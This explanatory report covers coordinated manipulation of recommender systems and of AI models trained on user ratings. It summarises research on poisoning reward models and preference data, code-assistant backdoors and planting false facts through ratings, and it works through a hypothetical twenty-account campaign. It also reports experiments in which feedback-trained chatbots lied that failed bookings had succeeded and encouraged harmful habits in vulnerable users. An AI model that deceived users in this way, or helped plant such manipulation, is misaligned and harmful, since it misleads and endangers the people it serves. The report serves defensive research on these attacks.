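These figures show that outsiders can multiply a group's reach many times over, which supports part of the feedback-loop argument, but they don't show how much the recommender contributed. Appel and colleagues looked for evidence of its contribution in earlier experiments that had given some Facebook users a chronological feed or a feed without reshares. Both groups saw less content from the networks, but they also used Facebook less, and too few participants had seen network posts to separate the effect of the feed from the effect of spending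 less time on Facebook.

The figure of 37 million Facebook users also doesn't measure how much the networks increased exposure, because some of those users might have seen similar posts from other sources anyway. Not all the networks relied on free distribution. Rally Forge spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertising, possibly over a longer period than the study covers. That is thousands of times what the NATO centre paid for engagement in its test.

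Some of the outside resharing may have been coordinated too. Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network and told the researchers little about how. If it missed paid or organised supporters, the figures understate what the groups did themselves. The estimate of total reach is probably also too low, because it leaves out comments and any network that Meta never caught.

The people who saw the posts tended to be older, more conservative and more active on Facebook than the average user. Heavy users would be overrepresented even if every post had the same chance of being seen, because they scroll past more posts. These comparisons don't separate new accounts from old ones, so they don't show whether newcomers are easier to reach.

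People who see a post are not necessarily persuaded by it. People who had seen posts from two of the commercial networks were worse at telling true from false information, but this association largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. They caution that this does not prove the posts had no effect, because the groups may still have differed in ways the survey did not capture.

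### Where coordinated accounts sit in a network

Outside researchers rarely get view counts, so they often work with public retweets. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) used two Twitter datasets to estimate how much coordinated accounts could spread content, and the two gave very different results.

The first set came from the UK general election of 2019. The researchers reconstructed who had probably retweeted each post from whom, and marked accounts as coordinated if their behaviour was unusually similar. They then calculated:

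influence ratio = outsiders who retweeted directly from coordinated accounts / the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from any positions in the same chain

Suppose ten people retweet a politician's post and three others retweet it from one of those ten. If that one account is coordinated, its influence is 3. Its influence would have been 10 in the politician's position, so the ratio is 0.3.

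Di Marco and colleagues calculated this ratio for 4,116 chains of retweets. It was high mainly in small chains with few coordinated accounts. In larger chains it settled at around 0.1, so the accounts achieved about a tenth of what the best positions would have allowed. This shows that they were badly placed, although the best positions are known only in hindsight. The ratio doesn't measure how much the accounts added to a post's spread, because that depends on how far the post would have travelled without them.

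The second set contained state-backed campaigns that the platform had identified. Here the researchers simulated how a post would spread through 16 networks of past retweets. In each network, the coordinated accounts started with the post, and every account that received it had one 30% chance of passing it to each of its past retweeters. For comparison, they ran the same simulation from an equal number of central accounts and from accounts chosen at random.

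In most of the Iranian campaigns and in those linked to Ecuador and Cuba, the coordinated accounts spread the post further than the central accounts did. Campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse by this comparison. The number of coordinated accounts correlated only weakly with relative success (0.14), and the correlation was not statistically significant, which suggests that the accounts' position in the network mattered more than their number.

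Accounts that constantly retweet one another create many of the links that make them look central, which may partly explain the high scores. In the network for the United Arab Emirates, they made up 37% of all accounts. The simulation also assumes that people would share a new post as they had shared old ones. It therefore estimates a campaign's potential to spread content, while the Facebook study counted what people saw.

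Di Marco and colleagues checked whether the two methods caused the different answers. They extracted chains of retweets from the state-backed networks, applied the first method to them and mostly found high ratios. That makes a real difference between the campaigns more likely, but the chains came from the same retweet networks as the simulation, so they would share any bias in that data. The accounts in the UK data may also be a different kind of group, because sincere supporters of one party can behave in similar ways. The detection method may also have missed the accounts that mattered.

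### TikTok and Romania's cancelled election

The most prominent recent investigation concerns Romania's late-2024 presidential election. After Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round, the president's office declassified intelligence documents. According to Fortune (2024), these contained allegations against Georgescu and Russia, including claims of "massive" social media promotion and cyberattacks. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024) reports that Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously cancelled the election in early December and that the European Commission opened a case against TikTok less than two weeks later.

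The case falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), it covers TikTok's recommender systems, in particular the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service", as well as political advertisements and paid political content. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done enough in either area, including about risks specific to Romania and its language. It based its decision to open the case partly on the declassified documents and stressed that doing so did not prejudge the outcome.

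TikTok replied that it had protected its platform through more than 150 elections worldwide and did not accept paid political advertisements, according to Brussels Signal's *EU opens investigation into TikTok over Romania election interference* (2024). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global revenue (Euronews, 2024).

The cancelled election does not prove that coordinated accounts manipulated TikTok's recommender, though public discussion often treats it as proof. The court's ruling is a legal judgment about the election, and the Commission's announcement states a suspicion. Neither includes an estimate of how many extra people saw Georgescu's videos because of coordinated accounts. Even a final decision against TikTok might not settle that question, because the company can break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody exploited the weakness.

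The case was still open in early 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission was still collecting data about the 2024 and 2025 elections. TikTok had meanwhile introduced measures to better detect and label political accounts. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok on a separate matter. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concerns the possible harm to users' wellbeing from features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised feed.

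Independent checks have not supplied the missing information. KPMG, which audited TikTok's risk assessment for 2024, said that it lacked the information to form an opinion and referred to the Commission's open case. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reports this and argues that the evidence also points to failures well beyond TikTok. If other platforms, news coverage or ordinary campaigning contributed to Georgescu's result, his vote is an even poorer measure of what the accounts on TikTok achieved.

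Some of the data needed for a better estimate may still exist, because the European Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve data linked to the Romanian elections. An investigator who also had the ranking model from that time could measure the suspected accounts' immediate effect on recommendations by removing their likes and shares from the records, ranking the videos again and comparing the two results. The later effect would be harder to isolate, because the records would still contain the reactions of real users who saw the videos only because of those accounts.

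## How a user's rating changes an AI model

A chatbot doesn't look up ratings when it answers a question. If its developer trains it on ratings, the training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and every user then gets answers from the new weights. Ranking again without the suspect signals would therefore not remove their influence on a chatbot.

Few developers describe in detail what happens after a user taps the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The fullest account is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a language model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people gave to answers from the Meta AI chatbot.

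### From the button to the training data

The service logs the rating with the question, the answer and usually the rest of the conversation. Han and colleagues kept up to ten turns of history with each answer. They labelled an answer 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not, so a missing heart counted against an answer even if the user had liked it.

Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so Han and colleagues assembled a million training examples, 10% of which had a heart. This raised the odds of a heart from 1 to 999 in the log to 1 to 9 in the training data, so each heart counted about 111 times as much, relative to a message without one, as it would have in a random sample of the log. A group that leaves hearts therefore competes mainly with the 100,000 hearts in the training data and much less with the far larger number of messages that nobody reacted to.

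Developers can filter the data before training. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse. They tried to remove such misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but it hardly helped. In the end, they did no major filtering, kept hostile examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score later in training.

A rating can also lead to human review. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained teams review feedback on the Gemini chatbot. People who review ordinary chats also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. If the model learns from an answer a reviewer wrote, a coordinated group can draw attention to a topic but can't choose what the model learns about it.

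### The formulas that a rating enters

A developer can use the logged rating to train the chatbot directly, or to train a reward model whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. Both methods change a model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data.

The reward model that Han and colleagues built estimates p, the probability that a user will leave a heart. Its loss for one answer is:

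loss = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here s is the label, 1 or 0, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives the accordion answer a 10% chance of a heart. If the user leaves one, the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. If she doesn't, it is −ln(0.9), or 0.11. The heart, being less expected, moves the model's score nine times as far as its absence would.

When people compare two answers to the same question, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry loss, as Han and colleagues did with paid annotators' judgements of helpfulness:

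loss = −ln σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋))

x is the question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. R is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, so training on the comparison changes the model little.

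The reward model then scores new answers. In Meta's experiment, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the selected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The experiment used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7, the safety model 0.3, and the model trained on hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At this stage, the accordion rating affects the chatbot only through what the reward model learned from it.

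Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, use this loss for a pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ(β × [r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)]), where r(x, y) = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed earlier version. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change in these probabilities. Training starts with both versions identical, so r is 0 for both answers and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, making the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely reduces it to 0.626.

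A thumbs-up under a single answer has no rejected partner, so it doesn't fit this formula. Hillel and colleagues mainly use a method for single ratings, called KTO after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z])

The rating f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The baseline z is the average of r over the answers the new version would give to the same question. After a thumbs-up, the loss therefore falls if the rated answer becomes more likely by more than this average. In the accordion example, doubling the answer's probability while z stays near 0 lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.48.

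None of these formulas has a symbol for the person who gave the rating. Twenty ratings from one account therefore count as much as one rating each from twenty people, unless a developer adds such a symbol or limits beforehand how much each person can contribute.

### From the new weights to every user

A developer normally tests a new version of a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes test questions, spot checks by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. In the trial, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. A group could therefore affect both how a developer trains a model and which version it releases.

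Such a trial can involve few ratings. In Meta's, each version received at least a million prompts, and users left hearts on about 0.1% of the original version's answers, or about 1,000 per million. The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more, or about 97 more hearts per million answers. But Meta assigned users to the versions at random, so a group's hearts would normally be spread about equally across the versions and largely cancel out, unless its members could tell the versions apart.

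Han and colleagues also suggest using their reward model as a check before release, because its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions. This would be a poor defence against planted hearts, because a reward model that had learned from them would give high scores to the behaviour they promote. Han and colleagues also recommend separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

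Once the developer releases the new weights, even a user who opened her account that morning gets answers from them. Because all users share these weights, a change can reach her without any cold-start mechanism, but she notices it only if she asks a question whose answer it affects.

### What differs from a recommender

| | Recommender | AI model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the content | Artists, sellers and other users | The model itself |
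| When a signal takes effect | At once or at the next update, often within hours | Within hours for some coding tools, after weeks or months for many chatbots |
| Who gets the result | Usually a different ranking for each user | Everyone who uses that version |
| How far one signal generalises | To the item and to similar items or users | To any answer that shares a pattern with the rated one |
| What dilutes it | Other users' reactions to the same or competing items | Other ratings, paid annotators' judgements, safety data and the text the model learned from earlier |

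A group can upload the song it wants a music recommender to promote, but chatbot users can only reward answers that the model gives. They can influence those answers through the wording of their questions.

A model can generalise from ratings in ways that are hard to predict, as Meta's experiment showed. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

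Those hearts came from ordinary users with no common plan. The result shows that a pattern in ratings can spread to unrelated conversations, but the pattern had to appear across a very large number of ratings. The result doesn't show whether the effect of a few dozen ratings on one topic would spread as far, and the extra data in the last row of the table may prevent it.

### Twenty accounts and a rare topic

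Suppose a service logs 10,000 ratings a day, but on average only one every ten days is about accordion repair. Twenty coordinated accounts then each start asking about accordion repair once a day. They give the answer a thumbs-up if it recommends a certain brand of reed wax and a thumbs-down if it doesn't.

group's share of all ratings = 20 / 10,020 = 0.2%

group's share of ratings on the topic = 20 / 20.1 = 99.5%

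The group dominates the topic because there is hardly any ordinary data to outweigh, which is also why a tiny group can satisfy the rare-signal bound of Hardt and colleagues. But neither percentage predicts how much the model will change. The 99.5% would be a good guide if the model learned about accordions only from ratings of accordion answers. It also learned from millions of documents, and what it learns from ratings of piano and violin answers may carry over. Still, in experiments by Hillel and colleagues, hundreds of planted ratings did change what a model stated as fact.

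The next table shows what different safeguards would do over 30 days if the group gave 600 ratings on the topic and other users gave three. The figures are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Group's ratings left | Honest ratings left | Group's share of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 3 | 99.5% |
| At most ten ratings per account per day | 600 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Filter that blocks 18 of the 20 accounts | 60 | 3 | 95% |
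| One rating per account per topic each month | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| The same filter and the monthly cap together | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Removal of duplicates, if all the group's ratings are for one identical answer | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The daily cap has no effect because none of the accounts is unusually active. A cap has to limit the ratings on each topic, so the developer has to sort conversations by topic first. Filtering alone also works poorly. To reduce the group's share of the ratings to half, a filter would have to remove 597 of the group's 600 ratings and none of the three honest ones.

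The figure for removing duplicates is a best case. A chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice, so exact matching would leave most of the 600 in place. A developer could merge answers with the same meaning, but this would also merge the ratings of people who independently liked a good answer.

Giving user ratings a low weight reduces their influence relative to other training signals, but the group's share of the ratings stays the same. Suppose a developer adds up the weighted scores of several reward models, and the one trained on user ratings scores the answer with the brand name 0.5 points higher than the plain answer. With a weight of 0.3, the answer with the brand name gains 0.15 points, and with a weight of 0.1 it gains 0.05. If a helpfulness model with a weight of 0.7 scores the plain answer 0.1 points higher, that answer gains 0.07 points, which is enough to outweigh the user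 ratings at the lower weight but not at the higher one. However, if annotators never saw a question about accordions, the helpfulness model may score the two answers equally, and user ratings could then determine which answer scores higher even at the lower weight.

The group would reach few people in any case. If people ask about topics as often as they rate them, only one question in 100,000 is about accordion repair. The playlist experiments showed the same trade-off, with a small group doing best in contexts that few listeners reached. Changing the model's general tone would affect far more people, but to do that the group would have to compete with all 10,000 daily ratings.

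### Memory and personal settings

A chatbot can also start answering one user differently while its weights stay the same. Products with a memory feature save details about a user, such as her name or interests, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft offers separate controls for model training and personalisation in its consumer Copilot chatbot, so a user can opt out of training and still get answers based on her saved details. OpenAI also separates the two in ChatGPT's settings.

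If the twenty accounts all tell the chatbot that they prefer one brand of wax, it may later recommend that brand to each of them. Their saved preferences could affect other users' recommendations only if the developer also trained on the conversations.

The same rating may be used both to train the shared model and to personalise the user's own account. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers feedback that users give to Meta's AI, and lets the company use what it collects to personalise features, content and ads. Someone who rates answers and then sees them change in her own account therefore can't conclude that the shared model has changed. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat gives a better comparison because it neither uses nor creates memories. A clearer test would be to ask the old and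 new versions of the model the same questions many times, since answers vary even when nothing has changed.

### What developers say about their products

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers and found that all used people's chats for training by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. Ratings sometimes have separate rules. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out can still rate an answer, and OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. Google uses feedback even from people who have turned off activity saving, and includes up to 24 hours of their recent chats as context.

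GitHub began using ratings and other behaviour from individual users of its coding assistant on 24 April 2026. Meta says it continually adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data. It also removes duplicates and low-quality content, and says the labels on its data may include human ratings.

The clearest information about how quickly user feedback can change a model comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and gets over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company converts users' behaviour into a reward. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts its suggestion, loses 0.25 if she rejects it and gets 0 if it shows nothing. The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of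 acceptance is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

Cursor's larger Composer model learns from users' responses to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) and adjusts all the model's weights. After automated tests, the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

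| Product | What the developer says it uses or may use for training | Stated update frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | Ratings with the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | None for ratings |
| Claude, consumer plans | Ratings with the whole conversation | None |
| Gemini Apps | Ratings with recent chats | None |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Ratings and accepted or edited suggestions, unless the user opts out | None |
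| Microsoft Copilot, consumer version | Conversations, unless the user opts out | None |
| Meta AI | Interactions with its AI features | Data added on an ongoing basis |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours |

In an earlier announcement, Microsoft gave aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example of what its models can learn from, but its current privacy page doesn't say whether the company trains on ratings.

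OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. But if an employee presses a rating button, Anthropic may use that conversation. Administrators of team and enterprise plans can switch the button off. Google doesn't train on Workspace customers' data in Gemini Notebook even if they rate an answer, according to its *What happens when you send feedback*.

Fast updates leave less time to notice a campaign before it affects the model, but they don't increase the group's share of the ratings on a topic. In the accordion example, a five-hour batch would contain, on average, about four of the group's ratings and 0.02 honest ones, the same ratio as in a month. Fast updates may also reduce a small group's influence, because Cursor found its signal so noisy that it needed large batches to make progress, and four ratings could be too few to stand out from that noise.

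Most of these documents allow developers to train on ratings but don't confirm that any particular model was trained on them. OpenAI does say that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It also says that it released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but not how many used ratings. The developers in the table don't publish how many ratings they train on, how much weight those ratings have in current products, or any limit on ratings per account.

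Privacy measures can make it harder to limit each account's influence. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback, and Microsoft removes account identifiers before training. A developer that does this has to apply the limit before removing the IDs or replace each ID with a code that still shows which ratings came from the same account.

New transparency rules have added little detail so far. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its template for summaries of training data requires developers to disclose whether a model learned from user interactions. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the published summaries are very hard to find. In their first statements under California's disclosure law, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets, according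 to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

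## Experiments that steer language models through feedback

Developers disclose so little about the ratings they use that the best evidence on how far feedback can steer a model comes from researchers who train models themselves. Their experiments differ most in what the attacker controls. In some, the attacker writes complete training examples, including the answer the model should learn. In others, the attacker can only rate what the model produces, like the twenty accounts that ask about accordion repair. Steering a model is much easier when the attacker writes the answers, so success in those experiments is weak evidence of what raters could do.

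### Attackers who write or relabel the training data

The attacker has the most control in *Best-of-Venom*, an early study by Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024). Human judgements are expensive, so many developers use public datasets of them, to which an attacker could add records. Each planted record contained a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The attacker aimed to make the chatbot mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively, whatever the user asked.

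The researchers added 3,500 planted comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 to another of about 44,000, increases of 1% and 4.6%. The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence because the chatbot also learned to imitate preferred answers before the reward model was used, and planted texts made up 5.1% of the Reddit answers in that earlier step.

The poisoned reward model, which had 3 billion parameters (weights), scored planted answers above the original preferred ones 80.4% to 95.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. The attack caused most of this preference on the smaller dataset, where a clean reward model favoured such answers only 13.9% or 30.5% of the time. On the Reddit data, a clean model already favoured them 62.1% or 67.4% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written them and they were more polished than the average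 Reddit reply. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% in both cases.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward model to train a chatbot with 11 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. The researchers counted an attack as successful if, by the end, at least 10% of the top-scoring answers mentioned the name with the intended sentiment and the share was rising. Attacks succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. The name appeared in at least 95% of the answers in 10 of the 12 positive cases, but in 3% or less in five of the 12 negative cases.

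A chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in reply to nearly every question would be easy to notice, and the researchers acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive. The attack also depended on poisoning both training stages. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it picked few that contained the planted name unless most of the candidates did.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can't write any text but can swap the labels on existing comparisons, so that a rejected answer counts as the preferred one. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "offline" means that the developer collects all the judgements before training starts. The attacker has to know the whole dataset and change other people's judgements. A dishonest employee might manage that, but a group of users can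 change only its own ratings.

The paper analyses DPO for a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features. Every comparison pushes the model's weights in some direction, and flipping its label changes that push by:

change in push = o × β × (features of the first answer − features of the second answer)

Here o is +1 if the original label preferred the first answer and −1 if it preferred the second, and β is the same setting as in the DPO loss. The change is the same at every stage of training. To steer the model to a chosen target, the attacker therefore needs to find a set of labels whose changes add up to the right total. The number of flips has a lower limit:

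flips needed ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the honest data would push a model that already behaved as the attacker wanted. If G is 2 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least ten flips. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and for some targets no set exists.

In tests on Reddit comparisons, the attacks flipped 7 of 50 labels and 10 of 401. Yang and colleagues first chose a working set of labels to flip, then checked whether their methods could recover it, so the tests show that an attacker with full knowledge can choose flips efficiently. The researchers did not train a full language model, so the tests don't estimate how many flips would change a chatbot.

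### Users who correct code or change their own records

Some products let ordinary users write part of the training data. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied coding assistants that learn from users' corrections. When a user edits the suggested code, the system stores the edited version as the better answer. An attacker with only normal accounts can therefore choose text that the model learns.

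For their main test, the researchers built a local system and trained its 350-million-parameter code-completion model on five successive batches of public code, which stood in for user feedback. The last batch contained planted records that linked a common line of code, the trigger, to an unwanted continuation. Such a hidden link is called a backdoor. The table shows how often the model produced the unwanted text after the trigger.

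| Planted share of the last batch | Outdated security protocol | Advertisement | Malicious software library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (9 of 85,082 records) | 68.6% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| 0.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The résumé experiment by Hardt and colleagues affected only people who displayed the group's mark. Here, the triggers are lines that programmers write anyway, so nine records could change what people outside the group see.

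The effect of so few records soon wore off. When the researchers planted 0.01% in the first batch instead, one clean batch cut the success rate for the outdated protocol from 79.0% to 31.7% and the rates for the other two backdoors to zero. A second clean batch cut the outdated protocol's rate to zero too. With 1% planted, the success rates were still between 31.0% and 95.8% after four clean batches. Planting records again in the fifth batch restored the effect at every level, so a small group would have to keep contributing to maintain it.

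Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten malicious accounts would be enough on a service where 100,000 users share their data, if every account contributes equally. This estimate applies the 0.01% figure to users and assumes that the required number of records grows with the amount of honest data. If nine records were enough on a service of any size, one busy account could supply them.

A second experiment tested a system that uses feedback without training the model on it. When asked a question, some assistants search for similar past questions and add their corrected answers to the model's instructions. Sun and colleagues rebuilt such a system around OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It accepted 88 of 94 planted corrections, and more than half of 340 test questions retrieved at least one of them, but only 0.6% to 8.8% of the questions led to the output the attacker wanted. A planted example can take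 effect as soon as it enters the search collection, but the operator can remove its direct influence by deleting it. Removing that influence is much harder once a model has learned from the example.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* tests its theory by simulating a campaign in which readers change their own histories. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the records of 85,238 users of Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. Given a reader's history and four young-adult books, the model recommended two of the four. Each member of the campaign added one of ten little-known books to their shelf, along with an earlier book by at least one of the ten authors.

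The researchers then tested the model on readers outside the training data who had shelved one of the ten books. With unaltered records, it recommended the book in 47 of 149 cases. With the smallest change to members' histories, it recommended the book in 145. Including books by more of the authors in the histories did not improve the result further. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, and the readers in these cases got a book they wanted.

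However, the group was large, consisting of 80% of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. The paper predicts that smaller groups would work too, because the improvement was so large, but it tested only this size. The experiment shows that a language model can pick up a coordinated change in behaviour, but not that a few people are enough to cause one.

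### Attackers who can only ask and rate

The experiment by Hillel and colleagues most closely resembles the situation of a chatbot user with a thumbs-up button. The attacker writes the questions and rates the answers, but the model writes every answer. The attacker therefore words a question so that the model sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes the false one, then approves the false one. The attack succeeds if the model later gives the false answer to a normally worded question.

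Getting a model to produce the false answer was easy. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, did so in 47% and 68% of attempts, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 did so in 43%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they tested only this first step on it.

The main experiment used 2,000 rated examples to train Zephyr, including 200 that were planted. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that represented ordinary use. The planted material covered invented animals, false financial news (such as a sharp fall in share prices) and code that skips a security check.

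To find an upper limit, the researchers first let the attacker write the false answers about invented animals directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures should be grouped with the *Best-of-Venom* results, because both attacks require access that a user who can only rate responses doesn't have. The next table shows what ratings alone achieved.

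| Planted content | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | from 5% to 51% or 65% | no effect at normal volumes |
| False financial news | from 34% to 80.7% | no effect at normal volumes |
| Insecure code | up to 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for invented facts comes from prompts that more closely resembled the test questions. Each test question had two options, so random guessing would score 50%, and the results of 51% and 53% show no clear preference for the planted option. For invented facts this is still a large change, because the model rejected the falsehood 95% of the time before the attack. The shift on false news is clearer, although the untrained model already chose the false headline a third of the time.

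The attack on facts and news mostly failed on open questions, the kind people normally ask a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% planted, and the model kept returning to its original answers, even with 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted out of 10,000, the model gave the planted content in 16% of its answers.

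Making the model write insecure code took only the standard 200 planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to shift it from one to the other, whereas ratings about an invented animal have to displace what the model has learned. If they are right, a group is more likely to get a chatbot to favour one of several well-known brands than to treat a fictitious one as real. The accordion group would do best with a wax that the model already mentions sometimes.

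The planted ratings hardly changed the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of school and university subjects used to check general ability. The model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. After the ratings-only attacks, its score stayed at about 60% in the invented-facts attack and rose by 2% in the false-news attack. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attacks' effects. Similarly, Lam and Riedl found that average prediction error hardly changed when fake users took over the top of the film list.

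The results above come from KTO, the training method for single ratings. Hillel and colleagues repeated the test on invented facts with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but their numbers are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice (measured against the model before training) and 5% for open-ended answers. A developer's choice of training method may therefore greatly affect how exposed its chatbot is, and developers also use methods other than these two.

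### A small minority with no plan

A group can also change a model without intending to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with no attacker. The researchers had a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters talk to other language models, which played users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model on the ratings with KTO and used the updated version in the next round.

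In one set of therapy-like conversations, most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The other 98% of users rated conversations that looked different, so the 2% supplied all the feedback on their own kind of conversation and did not have to outvote the majority. A coordinated group might exploit the same separation by rating only conversations that share some feature, such as a stated age or occupation. The model would then behave the same way towards any new user with that feature. Williams and colleagues raised the possibility that users could deliberately train a model to behave harmfully towards people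 with a particular profile, but did not test it.

The 2% is a share of the users in therapy-style conversations, which may be only a small part of a chatbot's traffic, so it does not estimate the share of all users needed to change a general-purpose product.

This experiment also shows that repeated training can amplify small random differences between a model's answers. The original model almost never encouraged harmful habits, and no user worded a question specially to make it do so. But users rewarded the answers that leaned slightly towards encouraging them, and each round of training pushed the model further, so the behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Hillel and colleagues rely on special wording to produce the false answer from the start. A patient group might not need such wording on a service that retrains often, but this has not been tested.

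In another set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book tickets and could not see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

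Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem. With the 2% minority, scores for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, when every user rewarded that behaviour.

### The number of planted ratings or their share

These experiments don't establish whether a group needs a certain number of ratings or a certain share of them. Honest ratings make the group's task harder only if it needs a certain share; otherwise, a popular chatbot is no safer than an obscure one.

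The strongest evidence that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone rates its answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the dataset, even though the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Souly and colleagues report the same pattern for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

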